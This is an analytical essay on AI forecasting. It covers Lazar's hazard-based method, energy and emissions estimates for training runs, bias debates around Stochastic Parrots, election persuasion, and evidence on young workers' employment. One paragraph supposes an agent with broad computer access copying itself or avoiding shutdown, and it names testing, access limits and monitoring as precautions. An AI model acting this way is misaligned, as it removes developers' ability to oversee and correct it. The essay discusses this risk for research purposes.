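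According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the usual measures of capability do not give a system's reliability, which is the probability that it will keep working correctly, without unacceptable side effects, over repeated use. A system that succeeds at 99% of tasks has about a 37% chance of completing 100 independent tasks without a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic reliability tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as limited and unstandardised. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

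The shortfall is clearer where a failure could kill someone. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) puts the required failure rate for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous operation, and concludes that AI components cannot yet meet it. Better models also will not help with tasks that Raji and colleagues consider impossible, such as reading criminality from a face or learning where all crimes happen from police records that leave many of them out.

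Their advice to check whether a product works is therefore still good, especially for software that makes decisions about people. But a product can cause harm whether or not it works. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, argue that describing AI as hype is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding its effects. They mention governments revoking visas because AI tools flagged what someone had said. A person can lose a visa this way even if the tool misinterpreted the speech.

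### Lazar's case for looking ahead

Lazar accepts many of these criticisms but defends research that tries to identify ethical problems early. His main objection to existing forecasts is that they often rely on technological determinism, the belief that people can reliably predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties alone. He finds it in arguments that superintelligent AI would end human life whatever kind of world it entered, in older predictions that the internet would inevitably trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable opinion, and in newer ones that machine-written text would destroy democratic institutions on its own. These forecasters paid too little attention to how people and institutions respond to a technology and often repurpose it.

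Lazar thinks it is especially important to look ahead when four conditions hold:

1. The technology is improving rapidly.
2. New discoveries could reach the whole of society soon after researchers make them.
3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

Lazar argues that AI meets all four conditions, but calls the second contentious because Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to take a long time to become useful products. He replies that companies can now change software for billions of people with an update. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people, whereas by 2010 Facebook could apply new research on predicting clicks to 700 million users within months. This is good evidence that AI products can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that hospitals,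 courts or factories will reorganise their work at the same speed. On the fourth condition, Lazar argues that ethicists can help to shape AI systems, whereas with human cloning they can do little more than advise on whether to proceed.

The technological horizon limits how far ahead such research should look. Researchers should consider plausible extensions of present AI systems and assume that the surrounding social, political and economic structures stay roughly the same. If they let both the technology and these structures vary freely, they can construct almost any scenario, and they have no real system to study or improve.

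Even within the horizon, Lazar advises researchers to identify hazards and opportunities rather than forecast how everything will turn out. Hazards and opportunities are features of a system that would make particular harms or benefits more likely in present conditions. For example, AI agents might remain too unreliable for practical use, match a competent computer user or become far better than any human. A researcher can study each case without deciding which is most likely. If agents become capable while a few large platform companies dominate the economy, the agents will probably tend to concentrate power further. Lazar does not conclude that the platforms will end up in control, since other forces could counteract this tendency.

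He argues that conditional claims of this kind cannot plausibly add to hype, but this seems too confident. Nordmann had complained that writers begin with an "if" and then forget it, and readers can do the same. A researcher who states the condition clearly has made a more accurate claim, but journalists and politicians may still repeat only the alarming prediction.

Lazar also writes that academic reviewers often accept speculative papers that point out the dangers of a new technology, but are less forgiving of papers that imagine good uses for it. This would be a double standard between pessimism and optimism, not between AI ethics and AI safety. He offers no data on reviewers' decisions, so the claim rests on his impression as an experienced researcher.

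### The method applied to trust and extinction

A researcher using Lazar's method would break the prediction that AI will erode social trust into smaller claims. One such claim is that if AI systems can cheaply hold long, convincing conversations, and social media companies still let people open accounts without proving who they are, users will find it harder to tell whether a stranger online is a person. Another is that companies could reduce this hazard by labelling automated accounts or offering proof of identity. A researcher can defend both claims without knowing whether people will trust each other less in 2035. The method therefore supports the warning about automated accounts but not the broader prediction, because people might become more suspicious of everyone, or only of strangers, or rely more on sources they already know.

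The catastrophe claim needs the same treatment. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev quote at length a 2025 text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. MIRI predicts that misaligned superintelligence "will be motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity". A more cautious researcher could begin with AI agents that pursue long-term goals, and with competing companies that have reasons to give those agents wide access to their computers. An agent whose goals differed from its developer's might use that access to copy itself or avoid being shut down. Developers could test for such behaviour, restrict the agent's access and monitor what it does. Lazar's method permits this warning too, and the research and precautions that follow from it. It does not justify MIRI's use of "will", or any particular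 probability of extinction.

Dropping the last step of both predictions leaves two hazards that someone can study and reduce. This is fairer than rejecting one prediction as speculation and accepting the other as common sense, but it gives no way to compare the hazards. A government with a limited budget needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is, because researchers can always think of more hazards than anyone can guard against.

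### What follows if transformative AI is beyond the horizon

Lazar uses "transformative AI" for systems that would rapidly change almost every part of society and whose abilities are hard to anticipate in detail. He suspects it is near enough to prepare for, though he says reasonable experts disagree. He thinks there is a non-trivial chance it will arrive within a decade, probably from the companies that now lead the field and with a design broadly similar to that of current systems. He also expects the world to be recognisably like today's when it arrives. If he is right, researchers know enough to start preparing and can still influence the developers.

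He concludes that if he is wrong about this, ethical research on transformative AI is "neither feasible nor urgent". Researchers would then do better to gather evidence before deciding anything, since that evidence would make most of their earlier speculation redundant. The same objection would apply to detailed accounts of how AI will destroy humanity, of a world without work, and of the cures and discoveries that AI companies promise, because they all depend on the same unknown systems.

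But the danger could be real even if such research is impossible. If transformative AI is beyond the horizon, nobody can analyse its effects well, but those effects could still be severe. Lazar mentions one way to intervene in purely hypothetical systems, shutting down all AI research, but treats it as an extreme exception. Some people who fear extinction want governments to halt AI development, and they could be right even if transformative AI is beyond the horizon.

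Lazar's own method also has a weakness, because it holds society roughly constant while transformative AI would, by definition, change nearly all of it. He acknowledges that if transformative AI will affect everything, holding most of society constant is the riskier approach. He writes that researchers do better to explain how present institutions might turn into new ones, although this is risky too. The early steps of Carlsmith's argument, about what people will build and why they will deploy it, need much less guesswork about such changes than the later ones, which concern a world that AI has already badly damaged.

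### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for determinism in three rival accounts of AI's future. They chose MIRI's 2025 text, a 2023 manifesto by Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants faster technological progress, and the 2022 research philosophy of DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded. They compared the texts' claims about the future, society, science and people's power to change course.

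Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in the views of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI presents disaster as nearly certain unless governments build a global "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen presents prosperity as the natural result of free markets and new technology. DAIR rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed path, but Oldenburg and Papyshev read it as saying that AI will inevitably reinforce existing inequalities unless communities resist.

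The comparison rests on one text per group, which is too little to show what AI safety or AI ethics researchers generally believe. Manifestos also tend to sound more certain than research papers because they are written to win support. And a writer who predicts a bad outcome "unless" people act is not a strict determinist. DAIR treats refusing to build a harmful system as a reasonable choice, and refusing would be pointless if the future were fixed. The study is better evidence that both sides can understate how many futures are possible than that they do so equally.

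Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to learn mainly from the observed effects of AI and to treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate. They point to nuclear regulators, who revised their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and also used models of rare disasters. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect in an important way, because people who fear an AI takeover expect no second chance. They leave open whether smaller AI failures would provide enough warning.

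## How predictions about larger language models turned out

Developers have built far larger language models since *Stochastic Parrots* appeared in 2021, so readers can now compare some of the paper's warnings with what happened. The comparison needs rules, because a loosely worded warning can look right or wrong depending on how a reader interprets it afterwards.

### Rules for scoring a prediction

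The score depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What did the forecaster claim would happen?
2. By when?
3. Compared with what?
4. Did anyone act on the warning?

A prediction is easy to check when it specifies a quantity, a date and a starting point. In 2010, forecasters predicted that the world's data centres would use 70% more energy by 2018. This was clearly wrong. According to Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, energy use rose by only 6%, although computing capacity grew by 550%.

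Few warnings about language models are precise. Bender and colleagues gave no dates, and a reader can score either a weak version of each prediction, such as that AI would use more energy, or a strong one, such as that this energy use would noticeably harm people. The result also depends on the comparison, since a language model may be biased but no more so than a smaller model, or than the people whose work it takes over.

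The fourth question is harder, because a warning can prevent the harm it describes. Lazar gives the example of researchers who showed early on that software trained on past decisions would discriminate against minorities if organisations used it carelessly. They also proposed ways to reduce the bias and argued against using systems that nobody could fix. Lazar thinks the harm so far has been less severe than a reader of this research might have feared, and he credits the researchers. If he is right, someone who looked only at the outcome would wrongly call their warning exaggerated.

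A mild outcome is weaker evidence against a warning if people could have acted to prevent the harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a warning is sound, meaning that severe harm will follow if nobody acts, and a 60% chance that people will act in time to prevent it. If the warning is unsound, the harm will be mild whatever people do. The probability of a mild outcome is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8, and sound warnings account for 0.3 of this. After a mild outcome, the chance that the warning was sound falls from 50% to 0.3 / 0.8, or about 38%. If nobody had been able to act, it would fall to zero.

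This reasoning could excuse almost any failed prediction, so a forecaster who claims to have prevented a harm needs evidence. Amazon's decision to abandon its biased recruiting program is good evidence for one case. To show the same for the whole field, a researcher would need to compare organisations that tested their software with similar ones that did not. Lazar doesn't make this comparison or measure how much discrimination occurred.

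The same rule has to apply to AI safety. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, safety researchers cannot credit their warnings unless they can show which precautions prevented one.

### Energy: a wrong figure and a right direction

The warning about energy relied partly on a figure that was far too high. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) measured the power several language models drew during training. They multiplied this by the training times the models' developers reported, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the electricity into emissions using the US average per unit of electricity.

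The highest emissions estimate from Strubell and colleagues was for a search in which a program at Google tried out many designs for a translation model. Google had not published the search's energy use, so the researchers estimated that it would have taken eight graphics processors about 31 years and emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Training a standard model of the same type once emitted less than 0.1 tonnes.

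Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times less than the earlier estimate. Most of the team worked at Google and could consult its records. Google's chips and data centres were more efficient than Strubell and colleagues had assumed, which explains a factor of about 5. The larger error, a factor of 18.7, arose because Strubell and colleagues assumed that Google's program had used the full task throughout, when it had compared designs on a small version to save time. Patterson and colleagues acknowledged that this detail was easy to miss.

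The estimate of the search's cost seems to have been roughly right. Strubell and colleagues based their figure of about $150,000 on 32,623 hours of work by Google's own chips. Patterson and colleagues recorded 200 chips running for 6.8 days, or 32,640 hours in total. *Stochastic Parrots* repeated the cost estimate along with the emissions estimate, which was badly wrong.

Other writers made the error worse by assuming that developers repeat the search for every model, when Google ran it only once. Patterson and colleagues calculated in 2022 that training the model found by the search cost about $40 and produced 2.4 kilograms of carbon emissions, so this mistake exaggerated the emissions by a factor of about 120,000. They also quoted a 2021 article that used the 2019 study to predict that training a future model would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

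Strubell and other researchers later traced how rough estimates of AI's emissions turned into misinformation as journalists and scientists repeated them (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025, *Misinformation by Omission*). They also noted that developers were disclosing less about their models' environmental impact while demand for this information was growing.

However, the 2021 correction by Google's researchers also contained evidence that the warning was right about the trend. Patterson and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had already emitted 552 tonnes by training GPT-3, nearly twice the 284 tonnes that they showed was far too high for the search.

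#### The opposite forecast

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then shrink within the decade if the whole field adopted four practices: efficient model designs, chips made for machine learning, large cloud data centres, and locations with clean electricity. By their calculation, the four practices together let Google match the quality of a 2017 translation model in 2021 with 1/747 of the emissions. Google had also built GLaM, a language model that outperformed GPT-3 with about a fourteenth of the emissions. Machine learning had stayed at 10–15% of Google's energy use in three annual samples, each covering one week in April.

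The largest training runs have since moved in the opposite direction. The table gives estimates from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

| Model | Year | Estimated training emissions, in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 588 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5,184 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 2024 | 597 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,930 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 59,200 |
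| Grok 4 | 2025 | 72,816 |

These figures are uncertain too. The research group Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training emissions at about 154,000 tonnes, more than double Stanford's estimate. It assumed 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips and electricity from gas turbines, and warned that public statements by xAI, Grok's developer, were often vague. But even Stanford's estimate is about 256 times the mistaken 284 tonnes.

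Simple errors also persist. The 2026 AI Index chapter says that a year's use of GPT-4o could consume more water than 12 million people drink, while Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web summary of the same chapter, says 1.2 million. The smaller number is probably right, because even the chapter's highest estimate, about 1.6 million kilolitres, works out to only about a third of a litre a day for each of 12 million people.

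None of this strictly refutes the Google forecast. Its deadline is still some years away, and it covers total emissions from all training, not those of the largest model. It also depended on developers following good practice, and xAI ignored the advice about clean electricity when it used gas turbines. DeepSeek v3's emissions were close to GPT-3's, which shows that developers can still train a large model with relatively low emissions. But the condition about good practice also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, a fault that critics often find in warnings of harm.

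Total carbon emissions from training are unlikely to be shrinking, given the size of the largest runs. *Hugging Carbon* estimated that training the most popular models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had emitted about 60,000 tonnes. Stanford HAI estimated that training Grok 4 alone emitted more than that. Leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, but developers have increased the computation they use even faster.

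#### Electricity use in 2025 and 2026

Data centres' electricity use is a broader test, because it includes the energy that models need after training. According to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues wrote that the "long-feared explosion" in data centres' energy use had not materialised. This was true of the 2010s, but the percentage increase in 2025 alone was nearly three times that for the whole period from 2010 to 2018.

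There are only projections for 2026. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026), a news agency story from June, gave a forecast of 565 terawatt-hours, up 26.4% from 447 in 2025. The IEA's count for 2025 is higher, at 485, and a rise from there to 565 would be an increase of about 16%.

Early critics who extrapolated from the 2019 estimate paid too little attention to efficiency. Patterson and colleagues at Google were right about efficiency but did not foresee how much more computing people would want. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. However, generating video or having an AI agent carry out a task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, and the number of users tripled in a year. Total energy use is the number of tasks multiplied by the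 average energy per task. If the energy needed for a given task falls to a tenth, but the average request becomes eight times as demanding and people make twice as many requests, total use still rises by 60%.

Weidinger and colleagues had come closer in 2021 when they warned that developers might spend the savings from efficiency on larger models.

Larger models did lead to much greater energy use, as predicted. There is still little support for the stronger prediction that this would noticeably harm people in places like the Maldives. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity worldwide, and that figure includes a great deal of computing unrelated to AI.

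### Bias and the size of the model

*Stochastic Parrots* asked in its title whether language models can be too big. Yoav Goldberg, a specialist in language processing, replied in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that this was the wrong question. He agreed with most of the paper and recommended reading it, but argued that its warnings applied to language models of any size. A small model trained on bad text can also be racist or sexist, and is also hard to interpret. He worried that people would conclude that small models were safe.

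The energy figures support part of his argument. Switch Transformer, a Google model, has nearly nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, but Patterson and colleagues estimated that training it produced about an eighth of the emissions. It saves energy by using a tiny fraction of its parameters for each piece of text, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of environmental impact. Computation is only a rough measure, because some chips use much more energy than others for the same work. Training GPT-3 took about four times as much computation as training Switch Transformer but produced nearly eight times the emissions.

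Gebru answered on social media that the paper counted the size of the training data as part of a model's size. Goldberg replied that even then, the paper showed only that a large amount of data does not guarantee diversity or quality, and gave no reason to think a large collection of good text would be worse than a small one.

Goldberg went too far in writing that "not a single criticism or concern in the paper is actually about model size". Bender and colleagues had cited evidence that larger models were more likely to leak personal information from their training data. A reader replying to Goldberg's post also pointed out that size makes models harder to inspect. A model with only 100 parameters that wrote as well as GPT-3 would be much easier to understand, and researchers need several expensive processors to run the largest models. Size therefore affects how easily people can find bias,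 even if the amount of bias stays the same.

The prediction about bias combines two claims. The first is that language models would continue to reproduce prejudices from their training data, which could be true at any size. The second is that larger models would be more biased than smaller ones. The experiments on BERT and GPT-3 that Bender and colleagues cited on this point found bias in particular models, which supports the first claim but does not establish the second.

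To test the second claim, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same text and then treat them identically. Comparing GPT-3 with a model from 2026 would not work, because developers now train a model further after it has learned to predict text, partly to stop it from producing offensive answers. If the newer model gives fewer such answers, the improvement might come from this later training, from better data or from size. The comparison is also hard for outsiders because, according to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters or the amount of training data for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

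Researchers also need to test separately for open bias, where a model describes a group in insulting terms, and covert bias, where it treats people differently without mentioning the group, for example because of a name or dialect. A model might refuse to rank ethnic groups, yet recommend 70 of 100 job applicants with one kind of name and only 50 of 100 equally qualified applicants with another. Training that removes the insults would not necessarily remove this difference, so a fall in open bias is weak evidence that the model treats people fairly.

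According to another chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, recent studies found that later training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. Several leading models earned good safety ratings in normal use, but every model tested did worse when people tried to get round its safeguards. A good rating in normal use therefore doesn't show whether developers have removed a problem or only hidden it.

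Goldberg's other criticism was that Bender and colleagues wanted an unbiased model to reflect the world as they believed it should be, without acknowledging that this was a political choice. A model that reproduces language as people use it will contain slurs, and this can be useful. A program that has never seen a slur can't detect one, and a historian may want a model that preserves the attitudes in old documents. Several readers replied that the paper described risks but did not demand that every model avoid such language. Goldberg accepted this as a possible reading.

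The disagreement affects the score because it changes what a model's output is compared with. Suppose a model writes "woman doctor" exactly as often as its training text does. It is accurate by Goldberg's preferred standard, but Bender and colleagues could still object that the phrase treats male doctors as the norm. The reader who replied to Goldberg added that models can amplify the bias in their data. A model that did so would fail by both standards.

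### Machine-written text and elections

Lazar cites a 2023 article by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner as an example of premature predictions that machine-written text would destroy democracy. He contrasts such predictions with a more sober analysis of the 2024 elections by Simon and colleagues. In AI as Normal Technology (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that the election manipulation many people had expected had not happened.

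The strongest prediction, that machine-written text would bring down democratic institutions, has clearly failed so far. Many countries held elections in 2024, and their institutions did not fall because of it. But warnings about elections can also mean that people will use AI to deceive voters, that the deception will change some votes, or that it will change who wins. These claims need different evidence. A single documented attempt would confirm the first, while confirming the last requires estimating how people would have voted without the deception. Narayanan and Kapoor gave their verdict in one sentence and did not separate these claims.

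A campaign can change many votes without changing the result of an election. Suppose that 10 million people vote and the winner leads by 2 percentage points, or 200,000 votes. To produce a tie, 100,000 of the winner's supporters would have to switch to the loser. If machine-written messages reach a million of them and persuade 2%, only 20,000 will switch, which cuts the lead by 40,000 votes. That would be enough to overturn a lead of 30,000. An experiment in which AI changes people's minds therefore does not show that AI can decide a typical election, and AI may be persuasive even if it has no visible effect on an election.

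Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple software. They made the same prediction about forecasting political events. Alexander objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought human forecasting close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, so it can keep improving as AI does.

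Their prediction about persuasion is easier to test than most, because researchers can compare AI with trained people in an experiment. The main difficulty is that they don't define "meaningfully" numerically. Even if they are right, the risk to elections could remain. Voting for either candidate is seldom plainly against a person's interests, and an AI system could matter without being more persuasive than a trained campaigner, because a campaign could use it to hold millions of conversations at once, more cheaply than any team of people could.

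A quiet election in 2024 is weak evidence about later ones, because campaigns used that year's models and models have improved a great deal since. Precautions may also have reduced the harm. If companies and election officials took them because of the warnings, some predictions may look exaggerated because people acted on them. As with discrimination, anyone who makes this argument has to identify the precautions and show that they had an effect.

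### Whether scale misdirected research

Bender and colleagues recommended "research directions beyond ever larger language models". They argued that a model trained only on text has no access to meaning, and that high test scores could come from accidental clues in the tests. This argument has been a poor guide to what language models would be able to do. The leading models of 2026 complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they prove new results in mathematics, which a model can't do by exploiting clues in a badly designed test. Stanford HAI wrote in the 2026 AI Index that AI was advancing faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating and governing it.

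Their theory of meaning could still be correct, since it concerns how words connect to the world. But a reader in 2021 who inferred that larger language models were a dead end would have been wrong.

Size alone did not produce these abilities, however. Lazar thinks that before "reasoning" models arrived, a sceptic could plausibly have argued that language models could only improve so far. A model did the same amount of computation for every word, no matter how important the choice was. It also had to continue from what it had already written, even if that approach wasn't working. Developers greatly reduced both limitations by training models to work through a problem at length before answering, which let them return to an earlier step and try something else.

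Better data has also reduced the need for large models. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, performs comparably on several tests because its developers carefully selected its data and removed duplicates. On at least one of these tests, a 2025 mathematics competition, OLMo 3 scored well below the other models in Stanford's chart, at 78.1% compared with 91.3% to 95.7%. The overall comparison with Grok 4 still supports another recommendation in *Stochastic Parrots*, that developers should invest in selecting and documenting their data instead of "ingesting everything on the web".

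The claim that other approaches would have achieved more remains untested. The success of large models makes it less plausible without refuting it, because any alternative would now have to beat a much stronger record.

Bender and colleagues did much better on a related prediction, that rising costs would shut poorer research groups out of the field. Strubell and colleagues had expressed the same concern in 2019 and recommended a publicly funded computing service for universities. At the time, $150,000 for one experiment seemed remarkable. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, more than 3,000 times as much. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. Universities still produced about 68% of AI publications in 2024, but very few of them can build a leading model or afford to check a company's claims by training a similar one.

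### Harms that few people predicted

Scoring published predictions leaves out the harms that nobody predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is "AI psychosis", in which chatbots encourage a user's delusions. Some researchers had come close to predicting it. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues listed unsafe reliance on humanlike chatbots as an anticipated risk, and Bender and colleagues had explained why readers see intentions in text that a program wrote. But these researchers mostly worried that people would believe a model's false statements or tell it too much about themselves. In AI psychosis, the false belief can begin with the user, and the chatbot strengthens it.

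A set of predictions can do well on precision, the share of predicted harms that occur, but badly on recall, the share of actual harms that someone predicted. If researchers list 10 harms and 6 of them occur, their precision is 60%. If 12 harms occur in all, including those 6, their recall is 50%. The predictions about energy, bias and elections mostly test precision. The delusions are a failure of recall, or a partial success if "unsafe reliance" is broad enough to cover them.

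Forecasters can improve their recall by making longer lists and using vaguer terms. A prediction of "unsafe reliance", for example, could cover delusions, bad medical advice and emotional dependence, so it would probably have come true in some form whatever happened. A developer reading that prediction in 2022 would not have learned from it to test whether a chatbot goes along with a user who is losing touch with reality.

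## How predictions about jobs, surveillance and public attention turned out

Forecasts about jobs are easier to check than most warnings about language models, because governments and payroll companies count workers every month. The forecasts are also directly relevant to the charge of a double standard, since people on both sides of the dispute have made them.

### Fewer jobs or worse ones

In 2021 Acemoglu described lost jobs as perhaps the most ominous effect of AI. In its 2023 pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked whether people should automate away all jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who also warns of catastrophic risks, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (reported in Humlum and Vestergaard, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026). The AI Futures Project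 published a milder near-term scenario the same year, *AI 2027*, in which AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026, and junior programmers are struggling to find work.

Some AI ethics authors expect worse jobs rather than fewer jobs. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that AI was unlikely to replace most workers but would make their work worse. Weidinger and colleagues had included damage to job quality among the risks they anticipated. TechEquity, an advocacy group, is also sceptical of mass displacement in *AI & Jobs*, its review of 28 widely cited studies. The group counts 13 studies that find or predict significant job losses and argues that the most alarming ones have serious limitations.

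Acemoglu's 2021 case for expecting lasting job losses already included weak productivity growth. By 2025 he expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, which is not necessarily a retreat from that case.

Amodei's forecast has numbers and a deadline, so readers will be able to tell if it was wrong, though not before 2030. The prediction of worse jobs has neither, and readers have to decide whether "worse" refers to pay, hours, security or control over the work.

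### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of damage comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company. Their main sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks were to automation by language models, divided them into five groups, and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

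Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

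Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. This is compatible with a 19% shortfall among young workers in the more exposed occupations because that group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in those occupations at the start. The shortfall is therefore at most about 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19, or 1.1%, of all the jobs in the sample.

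The details give some reason to suspect that AI contributed to the fall in young workers' employment. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, as one would expect if managers were leaving junior posts empty. Employment of young workers also fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude to carry out tasks outright, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use it to help with their own work. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which makes high rates a less convincing explanation.

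However, exposed occupations also employ more graduates, who may have had other problems, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. Without adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for education halved this to 9 points. In a second sample, the adjustment reduced the fall from 19 points to 6, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because language models seem to be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as a range.

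The trend also started before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, up to mid-2020, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed. They have since lost about 30, which leaves them about 17 points below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, so a return to normal can't explain the whole decline.

The result depends heavily on the data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations widened by 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, and the true change could have been zero. In the ADP sample, which contains few very small firms, it widened by 13.2 points over a comparable period. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of their results, attributes the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration,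 and partly to the government's recent changes to its population weights. The economists describe their findings as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the diagnosis is flawed. According to a research review by Brookings, a US think tank, they found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and they attribute the decline to rising interest rates. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also dates the decline to before the release. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Iscenko and Millet also found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in these occupations fell roughly in parallel. This counts against the view that AI mainly replaces beginners.

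Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to rates, and their estimate hardly changed. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how rates affect office work.

### Evidence from other workers and other countries

Government records support part of the payroll finding. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used data that the US Census Bureau compiles from employers. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, compared new graduates by subject of study. Humlum and Vestergaard studied Denmark, where they could see which employers had adopted AI chatbots. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment in the summer of 2026.

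| Study | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker | US workers aged 22–24, in industries more and less exposed to AI | Employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New US graduates, in subjects more and less exposed to AI | Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for the most exposed |
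| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces that had and had not adopted chatbots, in 11 exposed occupations | No average effect on earnings or hours, with effects above 2% ruled out |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates, older graduates and young people without degrees | No significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment |

Tucker attributes most of the fall in employment to reduced hiring, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do, and estimates that interest-rate policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* similarly reports that fewer young people are moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, and that layoffs are not the main cause.

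The Danish results are the strongest evidence against AI as the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. They found that early-career employment had declined in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, early-career employment should have fallen more at the firms using them.

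This comparison would miss any effect that reached both groups of firms. If adopters used AI to win customers from their rivals, or if all employers expected AI to do junior work soon, both groups might hire 10% fewer beginners. The comparison would then show no difference, even though AI had caused the whole decline. The Danish records also end in December 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, says that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. He offered this as a reason to doubt that AI caused earlier layoffs, but if he is right, the Danish study also ended too soon to show how current AI affects employment.

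Fairlie and Wu used much more recent data, from the US government's monthly household survey up to August 2026. They focused on the summer because that is when new graduates look for work. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching, which added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate. Even with these graduates included, the summer of 2026 was not significantly worse than the previous four summers.

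The two studies can both be right, because unemployment is a narrow measure. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, and Fairlie and Wu left out graduates who had gone back to college. *Graduating into Disruption* attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, which would not raise unemployment.

The workforce as a whole shows little sign of disruption. Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab wrote for Brookings that the shares of US workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed remarkably steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the lab still found no connection between AI use and employment.

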